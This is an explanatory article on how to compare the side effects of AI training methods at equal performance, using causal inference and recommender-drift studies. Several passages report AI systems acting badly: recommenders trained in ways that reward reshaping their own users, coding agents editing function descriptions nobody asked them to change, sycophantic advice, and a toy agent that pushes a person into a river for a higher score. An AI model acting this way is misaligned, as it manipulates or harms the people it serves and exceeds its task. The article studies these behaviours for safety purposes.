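# Comparing the side effects of AI training methods at equal performance

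## What is a side effect of a training method, and why compare at equal performance?

A training method is the learning algorithm and the settings that engineers choose to produce an AI model. It does not include the task or the data, so two teams can build a news recommender from the same articles and clicks and still use different training methods. Performance is the finished system's score on the task its makers want it to do. This may be a recommender's accuracy (the share of clicks it predicts correctly), a game-playing program's reward (the points it collects), or a social media feed's engagement (how much people click, watch and reply). A side effect is a change the system causes that the performance score does not measure.

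The standard example of a side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that is quicker. Its designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so a system that pursues it may cause a lot of disruption for a tiny gain.

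Whether something counts as a side effect depends on what the score measures. An AI agent shopping for shoes on a person's behalf may also put an item in the website's cart that nobody requested. If the score checks only whether the right shoes are in the cart, the extra item is a side effect. Under the grading scheme in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), though, an extra item almost always means the agent has failed the task.

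Side effects can be good or bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions also changes how they drive, in ways people welcome. Most of the literature deals with undesired side effects, including *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020).

### Four kinds of side effect

User drift is a change in users' interests, or in who the users are, that the system causes. Suppose a news app puts angry political stories at the top. Some readers acquire a taste for them, others delete the app, and after a year the remaining audience clicks on angry stories more than the original one did. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) compared simulated recommenders at the same accuracy and pointed out that drift can itself raise the score. An app's accuracy can improve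 because its predictions get better or because its readers become easier to predict, and nobody can tell which has happened from the accuracy figure alone.

The vase example falls under environmental change. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Coding agents, which are programs that edit and run software for a user, can also have this kind of side effect. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents about 7,400 tasks and checked what else the agents changed. When told to fill in the missing body of a function, an agent built on the smolagents framework and the model GPT-5 also changed the description supplied with the function in 50.5% of cases. Established coding benchmarks mostly record whether the agent finished the job, so their scores don't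 reflect changes like these.

Influence is a change in what people believe or decide. Autocomplete suggestions, like those in email, can cause it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty, some with an assistant whose suggestions favored one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, those who had the biased assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those without it, and the shift extended to people who had accepted none of the suggestions.

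AI advice can influence people in the opposite direction from the one feared. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, in which participants received AI advice. The advice was measurably sycophantic, favoring considerations that supported what the person already leaned towards. Yet on average it moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to the large majority of expert predictions. The effect was weaker when the advice was more sycophantic. Researchers therefore have to measure influence, including its direction, and cannot infer it from a description of the system.

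Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on a new task. A company might train a general chatbot on chemistry questions and find that it now answers them well but writes worse code than before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measure forgetting as the drop in a model's scores on a range of unrelated older tasks after the new training.

Measuring any of these changes requires a baseline, which is what would have happened without the system or with a neutral one. Readers' interests shift with elections and football seasons whatever the app shows them. The autocomplete researchers used a group that wrote unaided as their baseline, and forgetting can be measured against the model before its new training. Choosing a baseline is harder for robots. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot whose penalty grows with any departure from the room's initial state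 will resist changes that people make. Comparing with a robot that stands still avoids this problem, but standing still is not always neutral. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve, where doing nothing means a crash.

### The vocabulary of a comparison

A *run* is one training of a model with given settings and one random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the order of the data. Results vary enough by chance that one run is weak evidence about a method. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) sets ten seeds as a practical minimum and warns against treating the many observations inside one run as independent. By that reasoning, a single run in which a recommender serves a million simulated users counts as one data point about its training method. A *checkpoint* is a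 copy of the model saved during a run. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the engineers choose and the model does not learn, such as the size of each learning step or the weight of a penalty.

Two training methods for language models come up repeatedly. In *supervised fine-tuning*, an already trained model learns to reproduce example answers from a fixed collection. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

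To express how much training has changed a model's behavior, researchers often use the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over possible answers it is

$$D_{KL}(p\|q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two are the same. Suppose a model answers "yes" to some question half the time before training and nine times in ten afterwards. With $p$ as the old distribution and $q$ as the new one, the divergence is 0.51 (in natural logarithms); with the two swapped it is 0.37. Authors therefore have to state which way round they take it.

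A *trade-off curve* plots a method's side effect against its performance as its settings vary. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of results that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different hyperparameters to find each method's frontier. This takes a lot of computing. Testing only one setting per method takes less, but Krishnamachari notes that it leaves authors open to the charge that they picked a flattering one.

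### Two methods, four numbers

A raw comparison of two training methods measures the average side effects of each, whatever their performance. This works well enough if the two perform alike, but often they do not, and performance and side effects tend to rise and fall together. A more active system affects more things, and sometimes the side effect is also a shortcut to the score, as with the vase. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained agents in a game world of living and dying cells and varied how much weight side effects had in training. Policies that did well on the task often had high side effects, and those with low side effects often did badly.

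Suppose we compare two methods, A and B, for training news recommenders. Each method can run at a setting that reaches 60% accuracy or one that reaches 70%. The table gives the user drift for each method at each setting, on a scale where 0 means that users' interests have not changed.

| | Drift at 60% accuracy | Drift at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.18 | 0.30 (normal setting) |
| Method B | 0.24 (normal setting) | 0.38 |

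A causes less drift than B at both accuracy levels, by 0.06 at 60% and by 0.08 at 70%. A's average drift is higher in the raw comparison, at 0.30 compared with 0.24 for B, only because operators normally run A at 70% accuracy and B at 60%.

The raw gap of 0.06 is the sum of two changes. Raising B from its normal setting to 70% accuracy increases its drift by 0.14, from 0.24 to 0.38. Replacing B with A at that accuracy then reduces drift by 0.08, to 0.30. In causal terms, 0.06 is the total effect of switching methods, and −0.08 is the direct effect at fixed performance.

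An operator who wants to limit drift, accepts 60% accuracy and has seen only the raw figures will choose method B and get a drift of 0.24. Method A would have given the same accuracy with a drift of 0.18.

Dividing drift by accuracy does not correct for the difference in accuracy. The ratio is 0.43 for A at its normal setting and 0.40 for B, so A still looks worse. Dividing would work only if drift grew in proportion to accuracy, but A's drift rises by two thirds while its accuracy rises by only a sixth.

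A matched comparison solves this by comparing side effects at the same level of performance. Each column of the table is a matched comparison. With all four numbers, we can also see that both of A's results are on the Pareto frontier and neither of B's is. We could not see this from the two normal settings alone, because A has higher accuracy there and B has less drift.

### The system that does nothing

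A raw comparison can also err in the other direction, by favoring useless systems. A recommender that shows no articles changes nobody's interests, and a cleaning robot that never leaves its dock breaks no vases, so both would rank first if we compared only side effects.

People who work on limiting the impact of AI have long known about this problem. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) lists as its second challenge, after defining impact, keeping the impact high enough that the system still does useful work. Naiff and Goel describe how the difficulty arises in practice. The usual approach is to train an agent to maximize $V-\mu P$, where $V$ is the value of completing the task, $P$ is a penalty for impact and $\mu$ is a weight the designer picks. If $\mu$ is too high, the agent does nothing. If it is too low, the agent may cause the harm that the penalty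 is meant to prevent. Designers hope for a safe and effective range in between, but it may be narrow or unstable, and they may misjudge where it ends.

Miret and colleagues observed the do-nothing case in one of their tasks, which required the agent to remove unwanted cells from a world that also changes by itself. An agent trained with a penalty on side effects caused very few of them but did not solve the task. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which introduced that game world, also reports agents that were too conservative or too inept to finish a level within 1,000 steps.

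A system that tries a task and fails can also appear to have fewer side effects, just as an idle one can. In the function-writing tests of Do and colleagues, GPT-5 changed the supplied descriptions in 31% of cases when run inside a framework called Agno, compared with 50.5% inside smolagents. But the Agno version missed the task's objective in 71% of cases, and the smolagents version in under 10%. Nearly a third of the Agno version's files were not valid code, and the check for altered descriptions needs code it can parse, so this may explain some of the lower rate.

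An agent can perform well with few side effects, however. In the same tests, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the descriptions in about 2% of cases and missed the objective in 1%. These results compare whole agents, including their models and software, rather than training methods, but they show why a low side-effect figure means little without the performance figure. A matched comparison accounts for performance, because a recommender that does nothing cannot reach 60% accuracy.

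Asking whether A or B is more harmful can mean two things. A regulator concerned with the apps already on people's phones needs to know which method does more harm as people use it. The raw figures show that this is A, at 0.30, assuming the drift is unwelcome. An engineer who must deliver 70% accuracy and is free to choose the method needs to know which does more harm for the same work, and that is B.

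## What did the first test of user drift at equal accuracy find?

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues trained simulated news recommenders by two methods and compared how much each method changed the users. Over time, one method caused more user drift than the other. But when the researchers plotted drift against accuracy, that method caused less drift than the other at low accuracy and more only above 60% accuracy. They attributed this to an incentive that only the stronger recommenders could exploit, though the way they built the plot allows another explanation.

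### Shifts that a system causes in its own data

Machine learning researchers usually assume that a system's inputs come from a fixed distribution. Krueger and colleagues introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in that distribution caused by the system's own behavior. If a crash-prediction system is trained in summer and used in winter, snowy roads will change its inputs, but this shift is not auto-induced because the system did not cause the snow.

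User drift is auto-induced, meaning the recommender itself causes it. It includes *covariate shift*, a change in who the users are, $P(x)$, and *concept shift*, a change in what a given user clicks, $P(y|x)$, where $x$ is the user and $y$ is the article clicked. Either shift can make clicks easier to predict, which gives the recommender an incentive to cause drift.

An incentive for a behavior is *present* if that behavior would raise the score; the term implies no motive. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner (a model in training) if training would produce the behavior more often than chance, given enough data and a large enough model. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it ends up behaving that way. With too little data, a learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive.

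If sports fans are easier to predict than other readers, a recommender has an incentive to drive the other readers away. This incentive stays hidden if training adjusts the recommender only according to whether it predicted the current click, because that calculation doesn't include tomorrow's visitors. Another training method could reveal the incentive without changing the score.

Hiding a recommender's incentive to change users does not stop users from changing. They may still change their minds after reading a good argument, and Krueger and colleagues do not want recommenders to prevent that.

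### How population-based training can reward drift

The method that caused more drift over time was population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*. Engineers use it to find good hyperparameters while models are still training. It trains many learners side by side and repeats four steps:

1. Each learner trains in the ordinary way for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
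2. The procedure scores every learner.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their weights (the numbers a network learns) and their hyperparameters.
4. It changes the hyperparameters at random, for example by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

The method often works well. On a set of 3D game levels, Jaderberg and colleagues raised the average score of one kind of agent from 93% to 106% of human performance. They also observed that the copying step quickly spreads the weights of agents that were lucky in their exploration.

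Ordinary training adjusts a recommender after each prediction, using only the error on that prediction. The selection step comes later, after the recommender's earlier choices have affected its users. A recommender whose users have become more predictable scores higher, and the procedure copies it. Selection can therefore favor weights that change users, even though nobody has altered the accuracy score or told the system to influence anyone.

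### Two small tests of hidden incentives

Before turning to recommenders, Krueger and colleagues built two much simpler tasks, which they call unit tests. In each, a learner can give up some performance now to make the task easier later. A training method passes if its learners ignore this opportunity.

The first is a prediction task. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero, so the best prediction for the current step is zero for each. The second number always has variance 1. The first has variance $\sigma^2$, unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, which makes the first number exactly zero. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes $\sigma^2$ from it on the next step. This lowers the long-run error if $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25, but a learner that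 minimizes only its current error should still predict zero.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −½ per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained agents to maximize only the current reward, so an agent that learns to cooperate has failed the test. Cooperation is harmless here, but it represents any behavior that gives up present reward to change future conditions.

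Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Population-based training often failed when populations were large and intervals were short. With more learners, it is more likely that one behaves unusually and scores well, and shorter intervals give selection more chances to spread that learner's weights.

Failures occurred even with selection after every step, when the score covered no future rounds. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because an agent's actions are correlated across rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −½. Selection on one round's reward can therefore favor cooperators.

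They then tested a longer time horizon separately. They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted learners to maximize their summed reward over an interval. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

An outer loop is not essential either. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the average reward of each action, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 experiments, even though it too counted only current rewards. To get this result, the researchers had to arrange the starting conditions, which included giving the agent an artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting. Without these conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

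### The news-recommender simulation

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty, $g_x$, which determines how often it visits, and an interest in each article type, $W_{x,y}$. A *softmax* turns the loyalties into visiting probabilities, making each probability proportional to the exponential of the loyalty. At every step, the simulation draws a user, the recommender picks an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article.

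After each visit, the simulation updates the user type $x$ that visited. If the recommender put article type $\hat y$ at the top, the changes are

$$g_x \leftarrow g_x + 0.03\,W_{x,\hat y}, \qquad W_{x,\hat y} \leftarrow W_{x,\hat y}+0.003.$$

It then rescales that user type's interest vector to length 1. The first rule makes people return more often when they see things they like. The second makes them more interested in whatever they see. It represents the illusory truth effect, in which people are more inclined to believe a claim they have encountered before.

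If a user type has an interest of 0.5 in the article type it keeps seeing, each visit raises its loyalty by 0.015. Even if its interest stayed at 0.5, 100 visits would make it about 4.5 times as likely to appear as before, relative to a type whose loyalty had not changed. Small initial differences can therefore grow until one user type dominates.

Both training methods used 20 learners, each a small neural network with its own copy of the simulated users. The copies started out identical and then diverged. Population-based training selected learners by accuracy every 10 steps. Krueger and colleagues used only its copying step and left the hyperparameters unchanged, so copying was the only difference between the methods. They ran 20 trials of each method with matched random seeds.

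They measured the change in interests by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between a user type's initial and current interest vectors. It is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. They measured the change in who the users were by the KL divergence between the current and initial distributions of user types. If only one of ten equally common types remained, the divergence of the current distribution from the initial one would be $\ln 10$, about 2.3.

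The update rules produce some drift no matter what the recommender shows, so the experiment could only test whether population-based training made the drift faster or larger.

### More drift over time, but not at every accuracy

When the results are plotted over time, population-based training looks better on performance and worse on side effects. Its recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users both changed faster, and interests also changed more overall. The mix of users typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps.

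This comparison does not control for accuracy, and one method was more accurate for much of the run. Krueger and colleagues therefore also plotted drift in users' interests and in the mix of users against accuracy. At low accuracy, population-based training caused less of both kinds of drift than ordinary training, and it caused more only above 60% accuracy. They concluded that only relatively strong recommenders can detect the incentive that selection reveals.

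Taken at face value, the plot shows that which method causes less drift at equal performance depends on the accuracy level. An operator content with 50% accuracy would choose population-based training, and one who needed 70% would choose ordinary training.

The researchers leave this reversal out of the paper's introduction, where they write that recommenders trained with selection, "for the same level of performance, create larger changes in the user base", although this holds only above 60% accuracy.

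### Could the crossover arise without an incentive?

Each point on the accuracy plot is an average over all trials, learners and time-steps, so it mixes recommenders that have just reached a given accuracy with others that have held it for a long time. Drift builds up over a whole run, so two recommenders with equal accuracy at one moment can have accumulated very different amounts of drift.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and pointed out that accuracy also speeds up drift, because an accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often.

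These two facts alone could produce a crossover. Suppose that under either training method, drift grows by 1 unit per step while accuracy is below 60% and by 3 units per step above it. The methods differ only in speed, with population-based training passing 60% at step 300 and ordinary training at step 800. Both stop at step 2,000. Averaging over time-steps gives the following drift for these invented recommenders.

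| | Average drift below 60% accuracy | Average drift above 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | 150 | 2,850 |
| Ordinary training | 400 | 2,600 |

In this example, population-based training has less drift below 60% accuracy because it spends less time there, and more above 60% because it has been accurate for longer. Yet at any given accuracy, both methods change users at the same rate. The published crossover may not have arisen this way, but the published plot cannot rule it out. A plot of new drift per step against accuracy would be a better test, but the paper does not include one.

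The simulation also scored accuracy on users who had already drifted. Once a single user type makes up nearly all the visits, a recommender needs to learn only that type's tastes. A score of 70% late in a run may therefore take less skill than 60% at the start. Drift can raise a recommender's accuracy and move it to the right on the plot, so some of the high drift seen at high accuracy may have caused that accuracy. Testing each recommender on an unchanged copy of the original users would separate skill from drift.

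The simulation's printed rules also do not fit the reported accuracies. According to the paper's appendix, the simulation draws each click from a softmax of the user's interests. With ten article types and interests rescaled to length 1, that formula gives even a user's favorite article at most a 24% chance of a click, so no recommender could predict 60% of clicks. Either the code differed from the printed formula or the researchers defined accuracy in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues instead describe the interest value itself as the probability of a click, which would allow much higher accuracy. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to resolve this discrepancy first, since the 60% threshold depends on it.

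Krueger and colleagues varied the two update rates and found the same pattern only when loyalty changed faster than interests and the user types started out about equally common. They suspect the pattern depends on interests changing slowly because a recommender has to relearn its predictions when what users click changes.

### Context swapping, and a later rerun

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment during training. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies, learner $i$ spends step $t$ in copy $(i+t) \bmod N$. If a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Population-based training ranks learners against each other, so helping a rival lowers a learner's chance of being copied.

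In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

Swapping did not work in the recommender simulation. With population-based training, it made no significant difference to the speed or amount of drift. Without population-based training, it mainly hampered learning. The researchers believe swapping does not suit this task, because the simulated groups of users diverge and the best recommendations for one group may be wrong for another.

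Farquhar and colleagues reran the experiment with 100 random seeds, and the results were less favorable to swapping. At first, swapping slowed learning, so interests drifted less, and a researcher who had stopped then would have reported that swapping reduced drift. Later, swapping improved accuracy, and interests ended up drifting more than they did without it.

Farquhar and colleagues tried another remedy, which offers better evidence that the incentive matters. They kept population-based training but changed the selection score so that a recommender gained nothing from changing users' interests. One version scored recommenders as if users' interests had never changed. Another used the interests users would have developed if the recommender had chosen articles at random. A third assumed that each user's interest in their favorite topic grew slightly at every step.

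All three versions reduced the final drift in interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The learners had similar accuracy and differed only in how they were scored for selection, so selection on the original score must have caused part of the drift in this simulation. The mix of users changed about as fast as before. The researchers intended this because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service.

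Considerable drift remained after the incentive was removed. Even a recommender that picked articles at random changed users' interests somewhat, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. Random recommendations are therefore a useful baseline for the drift caused by showing people anything at all. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) also used a random recommender as a baseline, in its own simulator.

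Farquhar and colleagues plotted drift and accuracy separately over time. They did not plot drift against accuracy with and without population-based training, and nobody else appears to have repeated that comparison. The evidence for the reversal at 60% therefore still comes only from the original 20 trials.

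## What does a comparison at equal performance tell you, and when is it the wrong one?

A comparison at equal performance estimates how much side effects would change if engineers switched training methods and kept performance the same. It does not predict how much side effects would change if the switch also changed performance. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the results of actions, defines both quantities exactly. It also explains why matching two methods by selecting runs with equal scores can produce an apparent difference in side effects where none exists.

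### Total and direct effects

Let $M$ stand for the training method, $P$ for performance and $S$ for the side effect. In Judea Pearl's notation, $do(M=A)$ means that someone sets the method to A, whatever they would have used otherwise, while $M=A$ refers to the cases in which the method happened to be A. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* describes this as the difference between altering a variable and observing it.

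The total effect of switching from method B to method A is

$$TE = E[S\mid do(M=A)] - E[S\mid do(M=B)],$$

where $E$ is the average over runs. Performance is free to differ between the two methods, so the total effect includes any side effects that come from performing better.

The direct effect at fixed performance also sets performance to a chosen level $p$ under both methods:

$$CDE(p) = E[S\mid do(M=A),do(P=p)] - E[S\mid do(M=B),do(P=p)].$$

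Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this the controlled direct effect, hence the letters.

For the two invented news recommenders, switching from B to A had a total effect of +0.06, but a direct effect of −0.06 at 60% accuracy and −0.08 at 70%. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) points out that there is a separate controlled direct effect for every level of the variable held fixed, here accuracy. Which method has fewer side effects at equal performance may therefore depend on the level of performance, as it did in the simulation by Krueger and colleagues, where the ranking reversed at about 60% accuracy.

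Even with all four numbers, how much of the raw difference comes from performance depends on whether performance or the method changes first. If B first rises to 70% accuracy and A then replaces it, as in the earlier breakdown, performance accounts for 0.14. If A replaces B at 60% and then rises to 70%, performance accounts for 0.12. The total is +0.06 either way, and *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* gives formulas for both breakdowns. The two figures for performance would be equal only if the method made the same difference at both accuracy levels.

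### Performance is a mediator, not a confounder

Performance is a mediator, not a confounder that any fair comparison must remove. In the terms of *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022), a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, while a mediator is changed by the treatment and in turn changes the outcome. Engineers choose a training method first, and that choice partly determines the finished system's performance.

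To estimate a total effect correctly, researchers need to control for confounders but not mediators. Controlling for a mediator would block part of the effect they set out to measure, a mistake Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. A well-run raw comparison therefore correctly measures the total effect, and researchers need to match performance only if they want the direct effect.

Training length, computing power and tuning effort are the real confounders when they differ for reasons unrelated to the methods. Suppose laboratories with large computing budgets tend to prefer method A and also train everything for longer. If longer training increases drift, recommenders trained with A will show more drift even if the method makes no difference. Researchers have to equalize these factors before making either a raw or a matched comparison.

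Unequal tuning can distort a comparison. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026), which concerns networks that predict physical simulations, warns against comparing a carefully tuned new model with a barely tuned baseline. The imbalance can change the apparent gap by orders of magnitude. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) tuned every training algorithm in its comparison for this reason. That makes a raw comparison fairer, but it does not make performance equal, because tuning moves each algorithm towards its own limit.

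A quantity can be a confounder in one experiment and a mediator in another. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (2026), every model trained for the same number of epochs (passes through the data), but with different values of a setting called $p$. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the 95th percentile of the test loss, a measure of the model's worst errors on new data, from about 0.91 to 3.32. It also reduced the training loss from about 0.483 to 0.001, so the models with the worst errors had also fitted their training data far more closely. The paper calls training progress the main confounder and then compares settings at the same progress. Strictly, progress is a mediator here, because changing $p$ changed it. It would be a confounder if researchers who used high values of $p$ also happened to train for longer.

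### Setting performance is different from selecting runs

The direct effect is defined by $do(P=p)$, which means using some control to bring every run to level $p$. A common shortcut is to train many models by each method and compare only those that happened to score $p$. A small example shows how this shortcut can go wrong.

Let the method $M$ be 0 or 1, and let luck $U$ be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Luck stands for everything that varies between runs of the same method, such as the random seed. Performance is $P=M+U$, and the side effect is $S=U$. Switching from method 0 to method 1 therefore improves performance by one point and does not change the side effect.

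| Luck | Performance, method 0 | Performance, method 1 | Side effect, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The average side effect is 1 for both methods, so the raw comparison correctly shows no difference. But among the runs that scored 2, those from method 0 all had luck of 2 and a side effect of 2, while those from method 1 all had luck of 1 and a side effect of 1. Comparing only these runs makes method 1 appear to halve the side effect, and collecting more runs would not change this.

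Adjusting for performance statistically gives the same wrong answer. Since $U=P-M$, the side effect equals $P-M$, so regressing the side effect on performance and method yields an estimate that switching to method 1 reduces the side effect by one unit.

Setting every run to the same performance avoids the error. Suppose an engineer can add any amount $C$, positive or negative, to a run's performance without affecting its luck, so that $P=M+U+C$. The engineer brings every run to a score of 2, for example by adding 2 points to an unlucky run of method 0 and subtracting 1 point from a lucky run of method 1. All the runs stay in the comparison, and the average side effect is 1 for both methods.

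Selection fails because performance is a *collider*, a common effect of the method and luck. Among runs with the same score, those from the weaker method must have had better luck. If luck increases both performance and side effects, selection biases the comparison in favor of the method that performs better on average. The bias reverses if luck improves performance but reduces side effects.

Epidemiologists met this problem in studies of newborns. Smokers' babies were more likely to die overall, but among babies with low birth weight, smokers' babies were less likely to die. Cinelli and colleagues explain that this need not mean smoking protects small babies. If a non-smoker's baby is born small, something else must have caused the low weight, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that cause may be more dangerous than the mother's smoking.

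Random assignment does not prevent this problem. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) demonstrates this with an experiment on 1,234 people. Everyone read a short biography of a Colorado judge, and a random group also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The news lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. But among participants who placed themselves close to the judge politically, it appeared to raise support by 0.257. The news had made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing it.

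The mistake is common even among specialists in experiments. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experimental studies from three leading political science journals and found that 46.7% had selected on or controlled for a variable that the treatment could have affected.

Selecting runs to match performance can distort a comparison of training methods more when scores vary more between runs. If ten seeds of the same method all score within half a point of each other, luck can have little effect on the comparison. If scores vary widely and the high-scoring runs also have more side effects, researchers should be suspicious of a match made by selecting runs. This correlation alone does not prove bias, though, because higher performance may be causing the side effects in those runs.

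Principal stratification, which *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) compares with controlled direct effects, includes only cases that would meet the condition under either treatment. In the luck example, runs with luck of 2 would score at least 2 under both methods, and their side effect is 2 under both, so the comparison correctly finds no difference. Those runs are hard to identify because method 1's runs with scores of at least 2 include some with luck of 1, which would have scored below 2 under method 0, and in practice nobody observes luck directly. The textbook calls separating such mixtures nontrivial.

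Researchers can still use what they record during training. In *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, Huang (2026) used early training logs to reduce the uncertainty in comparisons of image models. Huang adjusted each model's results using only statistics from that model's own runs, and still reported the raw difference in means as the effect. This often helped, but searching all the logs for the statistic that correlated best with the result often added more noise than it removed.

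### When better performance causes more side effects

Performance and side effects can rise together because performance causes side effects, because side effects improve performance, or because something else raises both. Comparing methods at equal performance has a different effect in each case.

Farquhar and colleagues noted that accuracy itself speeds up drift in the simulated recommenders. Comparing two methods at the same accuracy removes this source of difference, so any remaining difference in drift is due to how the methods reach that accuracy.

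Matching on performance can remove the whole effect of a training method. Suppose drift is 0.20 for any recommender with 60% accuracy and 0.30 for any recommender with 70%, whatever the training method. The direct effect is then zero at both levels. But a company that switches from a method that gives 60% accuracy to one that gives 70% will still increase its users' drift by half. Telling the company that the switch makes no difference to users, based on the matched comparison, would be a mistake.

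### When side effects improve performance

When a recommender raises its score by driving away unpredictable readers, its score is partly due to that side effect, so two recommenders with equal scores may not be equally good at recommending.

Suppose recommenders A and B both predict 70% of their current readers' clicks. A would predict 62% of the clicks of the readers they started with, and B would predict 70%, so A has gained eight points by changing its audience. A comparison at equal scores therefore compares a weak recommender that changes its readers with a strong one that doesn't, as if the two were equally capable. If skill also increases drift, the comparison understates A's tendency to cause drift, because a version of A that was good enough to predict 70% of the original readers' clicks would cause more drift than the present one.

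Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give a formula that separates the two sources of a good score, which they call learning and steering. Let $R(\phi,\theta)$ be the error of model $\theta$ on a population that has been living with model $\phi$. The error that model $\theta$ makes on its own users is

$$R(\theta,\theta)=R(\phi,\theta)+\big[R(\theta,\theta)-R(\phi,\theta)\big].$$

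Let $\phi$ be whatever system the readers had before. Recommender A's error on its own readers is 30%, which is the sum of its 38% error on the original readers and a change of −8 points from steering. Recommender B has an error of 30% on both groups, so its steering term is zero.

To fix this, researchers can match the two methods on the learning term alone. In a simulation, they save a copy of every user before the recommender starts, then train it on the live users, who change as usual. To test the recommender, they restore the saved users, freeze their interests, and score how well it predicts their clicks. They match the two methods on this score but measure drift in the live users.

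An example from Farquhar and colleagues shows how much the choice of score can matter. An agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes and scores 10. If the score is instead calculated as if the person were still on the path, pushing earns nothing and the long path still earns 1. An agent that does not push cannot earn 10 by its own efforts, so the two agents cannot be compared at equal performance on the ordinary score.

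Held-out users have their own drawbacks. People's interests change even without a recommender, so a copy of the users from last year may no longer represent anyone. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a fixed copy only where they expect little change, and otherwise prefer to simulate how users would have developed under a neutral system. A recommender trained for months on users whose tastes have changed may also do badly on the original users because its knowledge is out of date rather than because it lacks skill.

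This precaution is unnecessary on some platforms. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change it could cause in its participants through any action available to it. They prove that this power limits how much a firm can gain from steering, as long as small changes in the data cause only small changes in the error. A weather app's score on current data reflects its skill because the app has almost no power over the weather, whereas a dominant video platform may strongly influence what people watch.

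### When something else causes both

Runs that perform well may also have more side effects because a third factor affects both, such as training length or, as in the table above, luck. If researchers can measure this common cause, they should equalize it directly. For example, training two methods for the same number of steps removes the influence of training length, so researchers don't also need to match performance for that purpose.

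If the common cause is hidden, selecting runs with equal scores creates a false difference between the methods. Setting performance with a control avoids this error, but it is unnecessary when performance doesn't influence the side effect. The direct effect at every performance level then equals the total effect, so the raw comparison gives the same answer with less work.

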